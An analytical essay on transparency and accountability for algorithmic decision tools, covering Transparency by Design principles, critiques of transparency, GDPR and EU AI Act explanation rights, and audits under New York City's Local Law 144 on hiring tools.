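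Transparency in practice can also fall short of accountability. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines an organisation as accountable if it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Publishing information achieves at most a small part of this. Wikipedia records every edit, yet a person or bot that adds a false claim may never have to justify it or face any penalty.

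Third, information gives people no more control if they can't understand it or have no alternative to the service. It may even leave them worse off, because a company that has disclosed a risk can treat it as the customer's responsibility.

The main example is how Facebook and Twitter removed posts in 2020, using both software and human moderators. A user whose post disappeared needed to know which passage broke which rule, and whether a person or a program had made the decision. The public needed totals, such as how many posts the companies removed and for which violations. The companies published some totals, which critics considered mostly for show. Individual users often got no useful explanation and had nowhere to take a complaint. To judge the whole system, researchers would have needed large-scale data on individual decisions and a close look at how the companies worked internally,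 including at the moderators, many of whom had outsourced jobs in the Philippines, India and Mexico.

Hiring tools have the same split between what one rejected applicant needs and what an auditor needs.

### Nine principles and one hiring tool

Felzmann and colleagues propose nine principles, called Transparency by Design, to bring practice closer to the ideal. They are addressed mainly to engineers and modelled on Privacy by Design, a set of principles from the 1990s that later became part of the GDPR. The nine principles are grouped into three phases: designing the system, informing people about it once it is in use, and managing transparency within the organisation.

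Suppose a company is building a tool that scores nurses' CVs, and hospitals will interview the top-scoring 20% of applicants. The table applies each principle to this case.

| Phase | Principle | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Be proactive | Decide before building the tool what applicants, hospitals and regulators will need to know |
| Design | 2. Treat transparency as an integrative process | Document where the CVs and labels came from, how the model uses them and which inferences it may draw |
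| Design | 3. Communicate for the audience | Write a plain account for applicants and a technical one for regulators |
| Information | 4. Explain the data processing | State which parts of a CV the tool reads and where a person can intervene |
| Information | 5. Explain and justify the criteria | Defend, for example, giving a lower score for a two-year career gap |
| Information | 6. Disclose risks | Warn that the tool may underrate nurses who trained abroad, and describe what the company has done about it |
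| Management | 7. Ensure inspectability | Let qualified outsiders test the tool and examine its records |
| Management | 8. Respond to concerns | Name a qualified contact who answers individual queries promptly, and put faults right |
| Management | 9. Report regularly | Publish how many CVs the tool has scored, for which hospitals and with what outcomes, compared with other ways of selecting nurses |

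The fifth principle requires a justification, which no explanation method can produce. SHAP might show that a career gap took four points off a nurse's score. The company would still have to argue that a gap is an acceptable basis for judging nurses, that it is relevant to the job, and that the inference is statistically reliable. If most of the gaps were parental leave, the company might find it hard to argue that they are an acceptable basis, even with good statistics.

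### Inspectability

Principle 7 matters most to an auditor. It requires traceability, which means keeping records good enough for someone to reconstruct a decision. For each nurse, the company might store the model version, the facts extracted from her CV, and the resulting score. Without the version number, an auditor could not rerun last spring's decisions after the model was updated.

The principle also requires auditability, meaning that qualified outsiders can obtain and judge the relevant information. The company needs staff who can explain the basic technical logic to an auditor, including the machine-learning approach and software libraries. The auditor must be able to try counterfactuals on a wide range of typical and unusual cases, for instance by adding a career gap to 500 CVs and recording how the scores change. Felzmann and colleagues endorse an earlier set of principles that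 calls for detailed documentation, a suitable interface for automated queries, and terms of use that permit testing. They also want companies to give scientists access and submit their systems to peer review.

This would give an auditor black-box access and a good deal of outside-the-box access. The principle does not specify whether she may see the weights, how many cases she should test, or what result counts as a failure.

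Those omissions matter because a company can pass an inspection and still treat applicants unequally, as pymetrics did. Regular reporting would not necessarily have exposed the disparities, because Felzmann and colleagues ask for aggregate information, and pymetrics's pooled figures looked acceptable. Engineers following the framework would look for bias, but it gives them no measure of fairness, so a company could follow all nine principles and still sell an unfair tool.

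Felzmann and colleagues describe their framework as a tool for reflection, somewhere between general ethical principles and engineering, and say that it offers no technical tools. A less obvious weakness is that they assume a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which Rudin disputes for tabular data. An engineer who accepts the trade-off may never build a readable model to test whether it exists for her data.

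Later work has used the framework more than tested it. *A Transparency Index Framework for AI in Education* (2022) draws on the framework's view of transparency as a process that runs through a tool's whole development. *Path To Gain Functional Transparency In Artificial Intelligence With Meaningful Explainability* (2023) proposes principles with the same three parts. No published experiment seems to have compared tools built on the nine principles with tools built without them.

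*IEEE P7001*, a proposed engineering standard, comes closer to something an auditor could check. It sets out levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups of stakeholders, and defines each level above zero as a requirement that a system either meets or does not. Depending on the level, an accident investigator might learn nothing about what went wrong or might get a very detailed timeline. But a tool could reach a high level and still behave badly, because the scale measures only whether people can find out how it behaves.

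### Looking across a system

More basically, *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) questions whether looking inside a system is the right aim at all. It lists ten limits of transparency. Several overlap with those above, but others concern the act of looking itself. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access to the system could not say precisely where the problem lay. Code and training data give only a snapshot of a system that keeps changing. An organisation ordered to disclose its records can print them all out and leave the reader to search hundreds of reams of paper.

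Ananny and Crawford recommend examining a model together with the people, data and institutions around it, instead of only looking inside it. This advice is useful for the health tool that predicted spending and for risk scores built on arrests, but less useful for the portable X-ray machines, where an auditor needed a clue from inside the model.

Ananny and Crawford accept that holding a system to account may require access to its code, but say the code alone is not enough. Their advice is hard to act on because an auditor told to look across a hiring system could reasonably study the vendor, the employers, the job market and the schools, and she has no rule for when to stop. *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* tries to make their argument practical by proposing written and visual accounts of public-sector systems that different groups of the public could use.

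### An audience that can object

Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that holding an algorithm to account also requires a critical audience, meaning people with the interest, time and skill to question it. They draw on fieldwork on eight models in government and industry. One was the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. Its developers made it open source so that anyone could examine it, but found that very few people read the documentation. The developers also felt that people were less inclined to contest the results once the model was open. People apparently found the model more believable because it was labelled "open source".

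Expert reviewers can have blind spots. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British government model that simulates pensions. The office was well qualified because it used the same type of model, but for that reason it was unlikely to ask whether this was the right type. Even insiders may understand only part of a model. One Pensim2 developer could apply the model's parameters but had "no idea" how they had been derived.

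The evidence from the 2050 Calculator is the developers' impression. Neither model decides what happens to a particular person, and people have a stronger motive to read about a tool that has refused them a loan. A critical audience can also be small. A handful of ProPublica journalists started a dispute about COMPAS that has lasted a decade. If almost nobody reads a vendor's documentation, that is a reason to pay someone competent to read it and to give their findings some force.

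### Reasons that anyone can check

An attentive audience brings a different danger, according to the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*. Nguyen is concerned with experts who must justify themselves to the general public. The argument has four steps:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts cannot grasp many of the experts' real reasons.
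3. Experts therefore come under pressure to give reasons that non-experts can grasp.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

The second step depends partly on tacit skill. An experienced paediatrician can see at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention without being able to explain what the evidence is.

Nguyen describes three forms the distortion can take. Suppose a recruiter thinks a candidate with a low score is better than the scoring tool suggests, and her employer wants a written reason for every departure from the score. She might invent a reason (deception), or override the tool only when she can find a presentable one (limitation). She might also start to choose candidates for their scores, because a score is easy to defend (guidance). Her employer would then have complete records but would no longer benefit from her judgement.

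Published figures can do similar damage. For years, the website Charity Navigator rated charities largely by how little they spent on overheads, which pushed some of them to employ too few staff. The US State Department judged other countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would appear to be failing.

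People who build a model can start optimizing for any figure they must publish. Pymetrics, for instance, chose its models using its own fairness test, so passing that test became weaker evidence of how a model would treat real applicants.

A difficulty with this argument is that a recruiter's hunch may be prejudice, which looks the same from outside as tacit skill. Nguyen accepts that secrecy shelters corruption and bias as well as sensitivity and expertise, and he says that transparency is often reasonable and sometimes necessary. Monitoring is easiest to justify when the people being watched are likely to be biased and the people watching are careful and well informed. That favours giving detailed access to auditors, who can follow technical reasons, over publishing simple figures for everyone. An auditor could also compare how the recruiter's choices worked out for different groups, without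 asking her to explain every hunch.

### What disclosure can do

None of these critics wants organisations to keep their tools secret. In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) argue for transparency, which they define as people being able to get and understand enough relevant information for what they need to do. A doctor who knows a tool's limits is less likely to let it determine her judgement. Knowing what caused an error lets people work out who is to blame, and knowing the make-up of the training data gives them a better chance of spotting bias.

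By this definition, a company can claim to be transparent only to a particular audience for a particular purpose. For example, a statement of COMPAS's general principles would not have helped Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner who needed to prove that one wrong entry had changed his score.

Even required documents can fail to meet their readers' needs. *Transparency in healthcare AI* compared the information that EU rules prescribe for medical AI with what users need. It recommends including the mandatory information in a more comprehensive document that is easier to navigate, puts the most relevant facts first for each type of user, and has room for details about the particular hospital.

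Companies may have little incentive to be transparent. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice* drew on surveys and interviews with 59 people who build AI systems and have expertise in transparency. They reported that their organisations' leaders rarely made transparency a priority, partly because there was little pressure to comply with legislation, and they had little confidence in the available explanation tools. Felzmann and colleagues concede that organisations may not apply their principles when incentives discourage it. They suggest that legislators could eventually write Transparency by Design into law, as they did with Privacy by Design, but add that the GDPR has closed the gap between incentives and good design only "on paper".

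## Have legal rights to explanation and compulsory audits worked?

Legislators have tried to make organisations answer for opaque tools by giving refused applicants a right to an explanation and by requiring audits of the tools. Each measure can be judged by whether a wrongly refused applicant or a regulator could use the explanation or audit to prove an error or unfair treatment.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

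The GDPR requires more than the privacy notices that Felzmann and colleagues criticised. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers argued for years over whether that meant an explanation of the particular decision.

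The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

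An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency disclosed nothing more, and Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the decision. CK sued again, and the new court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to her. According to the expert, this included her personal data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check the information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

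The Court of Justice set a simpler requirement, that the agency must explain to CK, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the agency from explaining it. The judges suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. The agency would also have to explain any difference between the score it sent her and the one behind the refusal.

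Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must show the protected information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

### What CK could prove

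An explanation of this kind could help CK prove an error. If the agency had used an old address, for example, she could point that out and ask for a new decision. She could also cite the contradiction between the two scores as evidence.

CK would have much more trouble proving discrimination. In the loan example, telling the refused man that he needed an income of 1.0 would probably meet the standard the judges suggested, but he would learn nothing about how the lender treated group A. The expert's list of other people's scores might have helped, but only if it recorded each person's group. Under the ruling, a court or authority has to weigh those people's privacy before she can see any of their data.

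The GDPR gives rights to individuals, but a data protection authority is better placed to investigate a company than they are, because the regulation also lets the authority obtain all the personal data and other information it needs from the company.

The right is also slow to use. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling and the European one, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna. Few people would persist that long over a phone contract, although later applicants can rely on CK's case.

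Article 22 covers only decisions that are solely automated, but the Court of Justice reads this broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that a score itself counts as a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A credit agency therefore cannot avoid the duty because the phone company made the final choice. A recruiter who gives a score no more weight than an interview probably falls outside the rule.

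### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act should help the recruiter's rejected applicants. *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if the decision was not solely automated. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, but it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

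A person who wants an explanation must ask the organisation that used the tool, not the vendor that built it. An employer that has only the vendor's written summaries, like those from Manatal and Talenteria, may be unable to give a faithful explanation.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act has hardly had a chance to work. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). But in July the European Union adopted an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 itself was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

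Some tools may be exempt for longer. The Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already in use on that date only if the design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design might never owe applicants an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have duties under the GDPR. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

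The Act gives regulators more useful powers. Bodies that enforce equality law can go through the national authority that supervises the market to obtain the documents that companies must keep about their high-risk systems. If the documents do not settle whether a system discriminates, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a technical test. A test could produce evidence about groups, which an explanation to one applicant cannot. However, companies do not have to keep most of the documents until December 2027.

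### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, under a law from the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the law, normally gives a lender 30 days to notify a refused applicant and either state the principal reasons or explain how to get them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The same requirements apply when a lender uses a neural network instead of a loan officer to make the decision.

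The notice can still be very short. According to the official commentary on the rule, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Under a separate law, someone refused because of a credit report can get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it. If the report includes somebody else's debt, the notice and the report may be all that person needs to find the mistake and dispute it.

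They would not help him show that the lender treats his racial group worse. Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, with exceptions such as mortgages. The rule is meant to prevent discrimination, but it also leaves most lenders without the records needed to calculate an impact ratio. Regulators have had to estimate borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses.

### What New York's employers must publish

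New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. For tools that select people, such as the résumé screener in the city's example, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios. For tools that only give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

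The median can be a poor guide to who gets the job. Suppose an employer scores 200 applicants and interviews the top 20.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Scored above the median | 50 | 50 |
| Interviewed | 16 | 4 |

The published impact ratio would be 1, because half of each group scored above the median. The ratio for interviews is 4/16, or 0.25.

The city sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool. Auditors may also pool records from several employers and different jobs, and the city's guidance does not distinguish an aggregate ratio from the ratio for a single position. That distinction mattered at pymetrics, where Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in individual positions even though the pooled ratios passed. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, warns that the employer, not the vendor, bears the legal risk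 (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

### Silence that nobody can interpret

Five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators searched for the required documents as a job seeker would. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

The researchers could not conclude that the roughly 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer gives its output enough weight, and each employer judges that for itself. Two employers could use the same model and have different duties because one says it gives the score less weight. An employer with no posted audit might use no such tool, have decided that the law did not apply, or have an audit that it preferred to hide. Wright and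 colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer has complied.

Employers have a financial reason to stay silent. Publishing a low impact ratio may give plaintiffs evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost far more than the maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

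This could also make the published results look better than the tools are. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 get good results and 40 get bad ones. If 15 employers with good results publish them and only one with bad results does, 94% of the published audits will show good results. Wright and colleagues found ratios that were nearly all above 0.8, and they suggest that employers' discretion may be part of the reason.

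A job seeker who did find an audit could do little with it. The information is meant to help candidates decide where to apply, but employers need not offer an alternative assessment unless another law requires it. Candidates also have no right to sue under Local Law 144. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book about hiring algorithms, called the law "absolutely toothless", according to the human resources association SHRM.

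### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year collecting every audit they could find, and by November 2024 they had 116 from 31 organisations. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is consistent with the earlier finding that almost all ratios were higher, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex.

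A regulator might use these figures as a reason to investigate, but would struggle to build a case on them. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not tell which job the employer used the tool for. Several employers seemed to have posted results from the same analysis, so a reader could not tell how much of the data came from any one of them. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because the ratio compares each group with the most selected one.

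Auditors may use invented test data if there are too few real records, and they did so in 16% of the audit reports. At least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such scores are bound to be about equal for every group and contain no information about the tool.

The most serious problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and a few audits had more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and another x applicants are unclassified, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between

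s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 Black applicants and 55% of White applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.91. Suppose also that another 50 applicants were unclassified. If all 50 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 33% if the tool rejected them all and 67% if it selected them all. The impact ratio could therefore be anything from 0.61 to 1.21.

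By this method, 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, and when they assumed instead that the unclassified applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. One auditor still declared that tools had "passed" various standards, including in audits where the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown.

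### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an assessment that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had phoned the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

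The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. All 32 had published something, so neither review could show how many other companies should have.

According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and check audits more closely. It declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, study why complaints were so rare, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because the law makes non-compliance so hard to detect. Timko and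 Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and has some interest in stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main figures.

### Individual rights or inspection by authorities

Supporters of individual rights can argue, as the Court of Justice did, that a person cannot contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The refused person often knows things that no auditor does, such as that a debt in her file is not hers. She can also act when the regulator lacks money or interest. This ability to act without the regulator became more important in the United States in April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order did not repeal the employment statute, so applicants can still sue.

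In 2023 Derek Mobley sued the software vendor Workday, saying that companies using its software had turned him down for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. According to Dunham, the judge has ruled that federal discrimination law can treat Workday as an employer, because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that it would never include in an explanation, but Mobley's was still undecided three years later.

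The argument for inspection by authorities is that people affected by unfairness between groups cannot see it themselves. CK could not have compared herself with other customers, however good an explanation she received. An authority can demand everyone's records and examine a secret formula without publishing it. It can also investigate on behalf of people who never suspected that a tool had treated them unfairly.

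New York's experience is weak evidence against this view, because the city did not inspect the tools itself. It let employers decide whether the law applied, choose and pay the auditor, and rely on other companies' data. The city's experience does show that requiring audits achieves little if the responsible agency waits for complaints from people who cannot tell that something is wrong.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the enforcing agency, so that all of them are public in one place, and that each audit identify the tool's version. These changes would have saved the researchers most of their searching and made it harder for employers to replace an old audit unnoticed. They would not reveal the employers that had decided the law did not cover them. To find those employers, the city would have to require every employer to declare which hiring tools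 it uses and how much weight it gives them, and then check some of the answers.
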